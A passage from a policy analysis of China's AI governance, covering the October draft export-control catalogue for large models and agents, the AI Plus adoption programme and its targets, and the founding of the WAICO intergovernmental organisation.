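Reuters relied on three anonymous sources. Two said the talks covered both closed and open models. One said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI startups. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would take effect. Neither the government bodies nor the companies commented, but later that month the consultancy Trivium China also reported that the ministry was consulting AI and chip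 firms about tighter export controls.

At a roundtable in May, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, legal experts had already suggested how such limits might work. Under their proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

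Officials were reacting partly to American models. Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit weaknesses in software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, said the country needed its own Mythos. However, restricting exports of Chinese models does not protect Chinese software from an American one. The fear of Mythos leads to export limits only if officials conclude that a comparable Chinese model would also be a weapon and that others should not have it.

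Washington had also set an example. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable after the company added safeguards, but in early July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that Chinese limits would mirror these moves. But the American order cannot explain how the wider Chinese effort began, because the Chinese authorities started investigating the Manus sale about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

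Industry participants warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the adoption of Chinese models abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Meanwhile, Chinese companies continued their open releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and Alibaba promised to publish those of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. The state news agency Xinhua celebrated both models in *China Focus* (2026).

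Xi Jinping had reaffirmed China's commitment to open source in a speech that month. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) suggests that one reason is the rare chance Chinese open models give Beijing to bring other countries onto Chinese technology while cheap, open American alternatives are scarce. Trivium also thought stronger controls on the distribution of weights were possible.

### What the October draft covers

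On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which require an export licence, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

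The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. These are the most important ones for models and agents:

| Proposed treatment | Technology |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Large models trained on China's "core data" |
| Prohibited | High-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Prohibited | AI technology for generating and altering malicious code |
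| Restricted | Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size |
| Restricted | Large models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world |
| Restricted | Agents that pass certain performance thresholds |
| Restricted | AI technology for finding weaknesses in software |

Chinese law classifies data by the harm that a leak or misuse could do, with core data at the top and important data below it. The ministries would ban the export of any model trained on core data, however weak. They would not ban a general-purpose model for its capability alone, so even China's strongest model could go abroad under a licence. In May, the legal experts had proposed stricter rules for frontier models.

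Rong lists three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's Ernie 5.0. DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller but ranked among the world's top ten. The compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably covers fewer Chinese models, since by the usual rule of thumb it is about ten times what V4 Pro took to train. Which models meet the ranking criterion depends on which ranking officials use and what American companies have just released. By Artificial Analysis' index, no Chinese model would have met it in early December.

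The thresholds for agents are detailed but hard to apply. One covers agents that can split a task into at least 20 linked steps, if they divide it correctly 80% of the time and complete 90% of the steps. Others cover systems in which at least 60 agents work together, or systems that can choose among at least 200 outside tools. The percentages mean little without a fixed set of tasks, because an agent that completes 90% of easy steps may fail at most hard ones.

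### What counts as an export

The basic test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said in published answers to questions on 16 October. The answers distinguish several ways in which a model can reach people abroad:

| Route | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service | Not an export |
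| A lightweight version runs on the user's own device | Not an export |
| The technology is already public as open source or in an academic paper | Outside the controls |
| A developer newly releases restricted technology as open source | An export, with an automatic licence |
| A Chinese company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | An export, which may qualify for an automatic licence |
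| A company installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

Beijing's approach is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which stopped foreigners from using a model that stayed on Anthropic's servers. Beijing would let foreigners use Chinese models but control who holds a copy. Baidu, for example, could keep selling access to Ernie 5.0 around the world, but would need a licence to install this closed model on a foreign bank's own servers.

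The draft treats past and future open releases differently. Kimi K3 is well above the size threshold, but its weights are already public, so the controls do not apply to them. Moonshot would need a licence to publish a new model of that size, which the ministry says it would grant almost as soon as the company applied. Developers may notice little difference in practice, but an application tells the government about a release before it happens, the only time a refusal could work.

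The ministry would also grant automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards, and computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. It promises further help with exports between members of WAICO, the new AI organisation in Shanghai.

Companies seem to have influenced the result. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said the ministries had changed some AI entries after the first draft and addressed many of the companies' concerns. That would help explain why officials discussed limits on foreign access in July but did not restrict ordinary access in October.

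### Registration before the final list

The draft was open for comment until 15 November, and the new controls take effect only when the ministries issue a final list, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect at once. Under Announcement No. 48, which introduced the draft, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad or licenses it for use there. It must also register when the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, the kind of change the authorities had tried to prevent with Manus.

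The company has to name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. Exports already under way on 16 October also count.

Six days later Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked for comment. The ministry describes registration as a way to learn about demand for exports and prevent risks, but the word "obtained" suggests that the companies received permission. If Yuyuan Tantian is right, Chinese developers may already need some form of clearance to publish a new model above the thresholds.

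### Why the state is doing this, and what it means for open models

Parts of the draft seem to imitate American controls, though imitation explains the form of Beijing's controls better than the decision to have them. The draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in the AI diffusion framework that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, and neither document restricts published weights. If Beijing is following Washington, Chinese open releases should continue until the United States restricts its own. But Beijing did not copy the American ban on foreign users, and Yuyuan Tantian presented the draft as a rejection of the American approach.

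Beijing might also want something to bargain with. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that Beijing and Washington had set up a dialogue on advanced AI only a month before the draft. The ministry says the controls are not aimed at any country. If leverage were the aim, officials would delay licences for American customers during a dispute and speed them up in return for concessions. They would have little reason to stop open releases, which no government can withhold from one country alone. Licence delays would put little pressure on companies such as Airbnb, which already run their own copies of Chinese models, and more on a company that needs the next version or wants to buy a Chinese startup.

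Fear of losing know-how explains more of what the authorities have done, including the Manus decision, the travel curbs and the rules on ownership. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, says the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. However, DeepSeek publishes both its weights and detailed papers on how it trained them, which gives foreigners much more than buying one startup would. The draft makes open release one of the easiest ways for technology to leave the country, whereas a government that cared only about leaks would make it the hardest.

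Beijing may accept these leaks because openness wins users abroad and because American developers, being ahead, have less to learn from Chinese models. If so, open releases should become rarer in any field where China takes the lead. The ministries set a precedent in July 2025 when they added battery-manufacturing technology to the catalogue, a move CSET reads as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in batteries. Developers might also keep publishing weights but say less about their training methods.

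The first reason the ministry gives is that criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. This explains the entries on hacking, but not the restrictions on models solely because they are large. It also fits badly with automatic licences for open releases, because anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. If officials take the danger seriously, they should refuse to let developers publish a model that is very good at hacking, even if it ranks low on other tests.

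Chinese officials have not yet had to decide whether to allow the release of a model as capable as Mythos. Kimi K3 was far weaker at hacking than the best American models, so allowing its release in July was an easier decision. If scaling01's trend line holds, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's general level around March 2027, though they might take longer to match its hacking ability. If the ministry grants an automatic licence to publish such a model, that would show that misuse was never its main concern.

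## AI Plus and the spread of AI through the Chinese economy

AI Plus, a much larger programme than China's controls on AI exports, is meant to spread AI inside the country. The State Council wants adoption to pass 90% by 2030 but has not made clear what the 90% refers to. The programme gives little attention to frontier models, and observers disagree about whether this means China has settled for second place at the frontier or is trying to reach first place in another way.

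### From Internet Plus to AI Plus

The "plus" stands for whatever sector officials want to change, as in "AI plus manufacturing". The State Council first used the formula in 2015, when it launched Internet Plus. The law firm Zhong Lun, in *“AI+” Initiative*, credits that programme with helping e-commerce, mobile payments, online travel services and social media grow. In 2016 the government added a plan for AI in smart homes, self-driving cars, wearables and robots, which CSET translated as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. Premier Li Qiang announced AI Plus in his work report of March 2024, and detailed instructions followed in August 2025.

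Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, talked to entrepreneurs and investors in China during the Internet Plus years. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, he concludes that the programme did speed things up, though nobody can fully separate its effect from growth already under way.

The success of Internet Plus is weak evidence that AI Plus will succeed, because Internet Plus was easy to join. A restaurant or a driver needed little more than an app to take orders and payments, but a factory that wants to use AI in production has to reorganise its work and needs either skilled staff or a specialised supplier.

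### What the State Council asked for

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) belongs to a class of Chinese documents called "opinions", which instruct provinces and ministries but do not bind companies as a law would. It names six fields:

| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Scientific models, shared datasets, AI tools for research |
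| Industry | AI in design, testing and production; smart farm machinery |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, household robots, digital assistants |
| Livelihoods | Assisted diagnosis, virtual teachers, care for elderly people |
| Governance | Government paperwork, disaster warning, policing, control of online content |
| Global cooperation | Help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

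The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society".

The State Council also promises support with data, compute, talent and finance, and wants officials to tolerate failed experiments. In one sentence, it asks them to assess the risk to jobs. Sheehan had not seen unemployment from AI addressed directly in such a high-level document before.

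### Ninety per cent of what?

CSET's English translation calls the 2027 target a "penetration rate" and the 2030 target an "adoption rate", but the Chinese original uses the same word, *pujilü*, for both. It is unclear what the word measures. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the aim as integrating AI into 90% of the economy, which goes beyond the text. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, interprets the target as the share of people who use AI, and compares it to the spread of mobile payments. The trade paper China Electronics News (2025) gives connected cars, AI phones and smart-home products as examples of the devices, and calls 70% an optimistic estimate.

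These readings give very different results. In a survey by the American bank Citi, nearly 70% of Chinese respondents used a chatbot or agent every day. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that only 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, according to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. By the first figure, China had almost met the 2027 target; by the second, it was less than a quarter of the way there. If officials count devices, a phone maker could move China closer to the target with a software update, even if no one changed how they work.

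The United States Studies Centre in Sydney says the government has given no guidance on measurement. Sheehan asked several people, including Chinese policy and legal experts, whether the figures cover the six fields or the whole economy, and got different answers. He thinks the exact percentages matter less than the signal they give officials. He is probably right, but a government announcement in 2027 that China has passed 70% will then be poor evidence of economic change.

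### AI in the five-year plan

In March 2026 the government made AI Plus part of its plan for 2026 to 2030. The Star counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from 11 in the previous plan. An economist in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from Stanford, found only six in the previous plan.

EUCLERA's English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* lists the same six fields in its summary of AI Plus but leaves out the 70% and 90% figures. The plan also commits the state to buying and leasing computing services, reducing the cost of compute for small and medium-sized firms, and building datasets for sectors such as energy, manufacturing and healthcare.

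The plan also includes frontier research on the feasibility of very large computing clusters and "pathways towards general AI". Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina contributor, notes that the annual work report published at the same time did not mention general AI. The report did call for faster use of AI agents and devices, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Costigan infers that officials see general AI as a longer-term goal and the use of existing AI as the immediate task.

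Another contributor, Ben Murphy, says the plan tries to correct an old weakness. State universities and institutes produce a larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in the United States, and their researchers often have little contact with the companies that could use their results. The previous plan called for giving companies a bigger role in innovation, and the new one devotes a whole chapter to it, which Murphy takes as an admission that the problem has got worse.

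### How a central target becomes local spending

Sheehan calls programmes like AI Plus "call-and-response" policies. The central government announces a priority and lists hundreds of things that might help. Local officials then look for projects that will earn them better performance reviews and faster promotion, and companies seek the subsidies. After the national AI plan of 2017, for example, the party chief of a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund.

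The south-western city of Chongqing responded to AI Plus by setting some targets higher than the national ones. In December 2025 its government promised to pass 70% penetration in 2026, a year ahead of the national deadline, and 80% in 2027. Its longer plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) ("Chongqing's AI development plan for 2026–2030"), matches the national target of 90% for 2030. The city therefore promises to be ahead of the country only in 2026 and 2027, when its present leaders are most likely to get the credit. The plan also aims for a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan (about $35 billion).

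Superiors judge regional leaders on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, according to Graylin and colleagues. None of these directly measures how well firms use AI. An official therefore has more reason to attract an AI company, which brings jobs and taxes, than to help an existing factory do the same work with fewer people.

Luong reports that local governments support the programme by subsidising the use of models and the purchase of model licences, in addition to the vouchers that cover part of a developer's cloud bill. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half.

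The state is also a large customer. The finance ministry has proposed that public buyers discount Chinese bids by 20% when they compare prices. A Chinese product priced at almost 125 yuan could then beat a foreign one priced at 100. The discount would help Chinese suppliers but would not by itself make government offices use more AI.

State-owned firms often buy first because the Communist Party can mobilise them most easily. Many of them, along with local governments, rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025. Sheehan quotes the newsletter ChinAI, which a few months later described the results as "shallow, narrow, and slow". He adds that state-owned firms are not known for technical talent or for being quick with new technology.

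### Less money than last time

Sheehan doubted in September 2025 that the usual method would work again, mainly because there was less money. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19%, as local governments lost income from land sales. Private investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, and many investors no longer trusted the government after its campaign against large technology companies.

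Sheehan also gave counterarguments. The richest cities, where most AI companies are, still had money. Even without new funds, the programme gave officials political cover to experiment and might encourage courts to let developers train on copyrighted work. On balance, he thought AI might spread quickly in China over the next decade, but not because of this policy.

Investment has since recovered, at least for the best-known developers. DeepSeek alone raised more in October 2026 than private investors had put into all Chinese AI companies in 2024. But factories need small specialised firms to fit models into their production lines, and DeepSeek's fundraising does not show that investors will fund those firms. Robotics is a partial exception, since it received 38.2% of Chinese AI venture capital in 2025, according to China Innovation Watch.

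### From directive to use: factories and hospitals

The government followed AI Plus with a more detailed manufacturing directive, whose title CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. It calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. According to CSET's full translation, it also calls for three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing and specialised models covering every industrial sector. Officials can easily count the benchmark enterprises, but that count will not measure how many ordinary factories have adopted AI.

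Unitree, one of China's leading robot makers, shows why a factory might wait to automate. About 80% of its assembly work was still manual in July 2026. The company made only 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoid robots in 2025, and Graylin found its manual process adequate at that scale. Unitree is trying to automate, but it has little reason to hurry until the savings justify the cost.

The State Council called for AI health assistants that everyone can use and for AI to help doctors with diagnosis. The five-year plan extends assisted diagnosis to local clinics. Developers have plenty of medical data. One firm told Graylin it had free access to records covering about 300 million patients a year.

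Some of the models also work fairly well. Researchers followed 150,000 people for 15 years and built a model that predicts serious heart problems over the next decade. The president of Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai was among those who presented the model, which had an AUC of about 0.78. This means that if one randomly chosen person will have such a problem and another won't, the model rates the first as higher risk about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUC measures only how well the model predicts, not whether doctors use it or patients live longer.

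Ran Guo, one of Graylin's co-authors, finds that medical AI products are held back because they have no one to pay for them. Public health insurance is often the real payer in Chinese healthcare, and companies can no longer expect it to reimburse AI as a separate item. They have to prove that their product saves the insurance system money, for example by preventing missed diagnoses or unnecessary procedures. Helping a doctor see more patients does not bring in enough revenue by itself.

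Health AI sells better as part of a product that insurance already covers. Guo heard of an image-reading system sold to Philips, which can recover the cost in the price of its equipment. Many health AI companies therefore prefer specialised tools to general medical models. Guo drew on two forums and conversations with five practitioners, so the account describes the business problem better than the state of the whole sector. Still, it explains how a hospital system with good data and a clear government order may adopt AI slowly.

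### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known argument that such problems of adoption will decide the contest between China and the United States. His argument begins with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which he defines in *China's AI Implementation Gap* as technologies that keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and yield their benefits only when other industries make complementary changes. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories.

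The economic gains from a new technology come late. In an interview published in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says electricity did not raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo. By then, spreading a technology widely matters more than having invented it first. Many years of faster growth also give a country more military and political influence.

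Ding's main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He argues that it overtook Britain and Germany by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across nearly all branches of manufacturing, which made its economy grow faster, rather than by dominating new industries such as chemicals and electricity.

Ding (2024) also argues, in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, that China is better at inventing than at spreading what it invents. He calls this a diffusion deficit and compares it to the Soviet Union's in the 1960s in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024). China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. A 2020 report found that fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun using data-based predictions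 to improve their business. Ding attributes part of the problem to censorship and data rules, which make foreign cloud services hard to use, and part to a shortage of AI specialists.

Sheehan disagrees about China's record and thinks the country has used diffusion very well for about 20 years to move from simple manufacturing to more valuable products. Some of Ding's data are also old, and a firm that was slow to adopt cloud computing in 2018 may be quicker to adopt a chatbot in 2026.

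One objection to Ding's theory is that AI can help researchers build better AI much more directly than electricity could help its inventors improve electrical technology. If the leading laboratories speed up their own work enough, they might gain a decisive lead long before AI has spread through the American or Chinese economy. Ding disagrees and expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades. The evidence that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic counts somewhat against him, though faster research at one laboratory falls well short of a permanent national advantage.

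The other objection is that a country can spread only the technology it can get. If American companies keep their strongest models for selected customers, China will have comparable models to spread only if its own developers are close to the frontier. In that case, diffusion and frontier research are less separate than Ding's contrast suggests.

### What the adoption data show

Measures from 2025 and 2026 partly support Ding's view of China:

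| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working-age people using AI, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% | Microsoft, in CSIS |
| Number of working-age people using AI | 150.4 million | 57.9 million | CSIS |
| Cloud utilisation rate | About 28% | About 60% | DigiChina |
| Cities with robotaxis, early 2026 | More than 20 | 6 | DigiChina |

China has 2.6 times as many users as the United States but a much lower rate of use. The total matters to a developer looking for customers and feedback, but the rate is more relevant to Ding's argument because productivity depends on how much of the workforce uses a technology well.

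The agency that compiles China's official internet statistics counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, according to ThePrint's *China's AI Push has scale. But substance?*. That is more than three times Microsoft's figure for working-age people five months later, so the two must define a user differently. The official number had more than doubled in six months, which suggests rapid growth under either definition. But the number of users doesn't show whether people's habits or the economy have changed, which is the question ThePrint raises.

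Respondents to Citi's survey spent an average of 49 minutes a day with AI, mostly on searches, writing and help with work, yet formal adoption in the workplace was still shallow. Many employees evidently use AI although their employers have not reorganised work around it. In Ding's theory, most of the gains come from that reorganisation.

Of these data, the figures on cloud computing come closest to comparing Chinese and American firms. In 2018 American firms used it at more than twice the rate of Chinese ones, and the ratio is about the same in DigiChina's newer figures. The gap probably overstates China's disadvantage in AI, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own machines. Still, it suggests that Chinese organisations have not caught up in a technology that makes AI much easier to adopt.

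The Chinese state spreads a technology quickly when the main obstacle is permission, as with robotaxis. Angela Zhang, a law professor who contributed to DigiChina's forum, explains that Chinese regulators set aside zones for robotaxi trials and wrote rules for liability and insurance as they went. The state has more trouble when thousands of firms each have to decide whether AI is worth the expense, and most of AI Plus depends on such decisions.

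### Idle machines and price wars

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina's forum that local governments built many data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard to demand or the local electricity supply. This helps explain why some inland data centres stood mostly idle while developers elsewhere were short of compute. The central government now wants more control over where data centres are built, and plans a national network to send work to idle ones. The network may rescue some of the investment, but it won't help where the chips are old or unsuitable.

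Subsidies also attract too many companies to the same business. More than 200 robotics firms exhibited at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, and participants spoke of "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that everyone works harder and nobody gains. They expected many of these firms to fail or merge within two years. Similar pressure had already sharply reduced the number of models on show, from more than 100 a year earlier. Such competition is only partly a failure for AI Plus, because a price war that ruins suppliers also makes AI cheaper for their customers.

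Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that rapid adoption may bring social unrest along with growth. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have already protested against Baidu's robotaxis. Since local leaders answer for jobs and stability, they may slow AI adoption in the places where it replaces the most workers, even though it could raise productivity a good deal there.

### Second place, or another route to first?

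AI Plus can be read as accepting American leadership at the frontier and concentrating on getting value from models that are good enough. The State Council's instructions contain nothing about AGI and little about frontier models. According to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*, a panel at Davos described China's ambition as turning AI into infrastructure like electricity or water, rather than winning a symbolic race.

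Company spending also fits this view. Luong reports that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, mostly to expand AI, while one estimate for China's main cloud companies was under $40 billion and another, for the whole country, was $98 billion. But export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so their low spending may reflect those limits rather than a choice to spend less.

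The opposing interpretation is that Beijing defines first place differently. Kyle Chan of Brookings says China is "running a different kind of race" (interview quoted in Culbreth, 2026, *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*). If Ding is right about how nations rise, a country could trail by several months in models and still gain more power from AI than the leader. Wide use could also improve the models themselves, according to Luong's argument about factory data. The five-year plan gives some support to this reading, since the government says it will "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".

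Sheehan thinks AI Plus is good evidence that China's leadership cares most about applications, because it directs so much of the country's scarce money, talent and chips toward them. He cannot rule out some analysts' suspicion that the public emphasis on applications hides a serious effort to build AGI.

AI Plus also has an obvious domestic purpose, which is to raise productivity. China's productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it, according to figures Ding cites, and the workforce is ageing. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* describes the programme mainly as a response to these problems, because a country with fewer resources has to use them more efficiently. The government would have good reason to spread AI even if China had the best models in the world.

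The targets fit this domestic explanation best. They set a level of adoption for China to reach, with no mention of overtaking the United States, and officials could meet them while American firms moved further ahead. AI Plus is therefore weak evidence that China is trying to take first place. It is also weak evidence that China has conceded it, because the same five-year plan continues to fund frontier research and self-reliance. The way Beijing divides scarce compute would be stronger evidence, since a government content with second place would give factories, hospitals and offices priority over large training runs when they competed for the same chips.

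## China's proposals for governing AI worldwide

AI Plus also promises help for developing countries and supports a leading role for the United Nations. Chinese leaders had been making similar proposals since October 2023, and in July 2026 they founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body, to carry them out. Russia, Brazil and Indonesia joined at once, while the United States, India and the members of the European Union stayed out.

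### From principles to an action plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. It was a non-binding list of principles. China asked companies that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of their customers' countries. It opposed exclusive groups that keep others from developing AI, and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral sanctions to disrupt supply chains. It also proposed testing AI systems according to their risk, keeping AI under human control, and giving developing countries more say. It supported talks within the UN on a new international institution to govern AI.

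Many governments could accept most of this, but the passage on supply chains described China's own problem, since Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before Xi spoke. Xiao (2026) treats this point as central in *China's vision for global AI governance*, an article for the state broadcaster CGTN, arguing that AI governance should not become a tool of technological containment.

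Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first international summit on AI safety. Britain hosted the summit and drafted the text. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, and the European Union agreed that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm by accident or through misuse. They promised to study these risks together and to base their policies on those risks. The declaration set no limits and created no body to check compliance, so signing it committed China to little.

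China was more selective afterwards. Its officials attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese resolution on AI capacity building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and develop AI. The resolution covers only non-military AI and encourages richer countries to share knowledge and support training. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", wording that Chinese diplomats can easily cite against export controls. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it.

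The United States co-sponsored China's General Assembly resolution on AI, and China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024. Both resolutions are recommendations, so neither government took on an obligation.

Chinese officials released the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual event that began in 2018 as a showcase for domestic policy. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, Thome (2026) describes how the authorities gradually turned the conference into a platform for proposals to the rest of the world.

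The plan has 13 points, many of them practical. They include digital infrastructure, data centres and scientific cooperation, according to Cameroon's telecoms regulator, ART. Others deal with common standards, open-source communities, energy use and safety. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (full text)* (2025) opens by describing AI as a potential international public good, meaning that every country should be able to benefit from it.

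Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation on the same day, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI plan, which aimed to export American AI to allies and counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

### What stayed the same and what changed

China's own texts have kept to four ideas since 2023: each state should govern AI as it sees fit within its borders, poorer countries should be able to use AI to develop, the UN should have the leading role, and no group of countries should shut others out. Beijing promotes the same ideas in regional organisations. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation agreed to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", as Geopolitechs'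 *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* records. Xi called for coordination in the same three areas in Shanghai in July 2026.

Sovereignty appeals to many governments partly because they can interpret it differently. A small country may want to avoid depending on terms set by one foreign company. The Chinese government also wants to decide, without criticism from abroad, what chatbots may tell its citizens. Both can sign a text that promises respect for different models of governance.

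China's role changed more than its principles. In 2023 it mostly asked other countries not to obstruct it or exclude anyone. By 2026 it was offering models, training and an organisation. Thome connects this growing confidence with the success abroad of models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. The timing partly supports this, since Li proposed the organisation six months after DeepSeek released R1. But the UN resolution on capacity building came half a year before R1, so China was already courting developing countries with promises of help, which better models later made more believable.

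Chinese leaders also began to talk more about safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in DigiChina's forum on the 2026 conference that safety used to come near the end of leaders' speeches, or in a brief list with other topics. When Chinese models were well behind, officials saw dangers from the models themselves as distant. Lu thinks a government seeking to lead internationally now has to show that it shares foreign concerns. However, the 2023 Initiative had already mentioned testing and human control. Lu adds that China still imposes only modest requirements on the general-purpose models themselves.

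China's position on the UN changed in practice, though its wording hardly did. In 2023 China supported talks within the UN on a new institution, but in 2026 it founded one outside the UN, with headquarters in Shanghai.

### The founding agreement

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of the other founders signed the agreement establishing WAICO on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its task is to promote AI cooperation and global AI governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

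The fullest public description of WAICO comes from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. Any state can apply for full membership.

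SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to encourage them to build open-source projects together. The third is to support the UN's work on AI and development. None of these priorities limits what members may build or gives anyone a right to inspect their systems.

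RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, gives more attention to technical standards. It lists harmonising standards and making different countries' systems work together among WAICO's main functions. Standards can determine who wins a contract. If a health ministry requires every diagnostic tool to exchange data in a certain format, a company that already uses the format can bid immediately, while its competitors must first adapt their products. A country that gets its own format adopted abroad therefore helps its companies without ordering anyone to buy from them.

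Neither SESEC nor the Chinese ministry gives a budget for WAICO, a formula for sharing its costs or a voting rule for its Council. These details will largely determine how independent the organisation is. If China provides most of the money and staff, it can steer the work even if every member has one vote.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Twenty-nine countries signed at the ceremony and eight more on 30 and 31 July. The table follows SESEC's list and its grouping by region.

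| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
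| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November China counted 38 founding members, including those that signed after the ceremony. The first 37 have about 40% of the world's population, although SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half the world's territory and population. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the 37 members' combined population.

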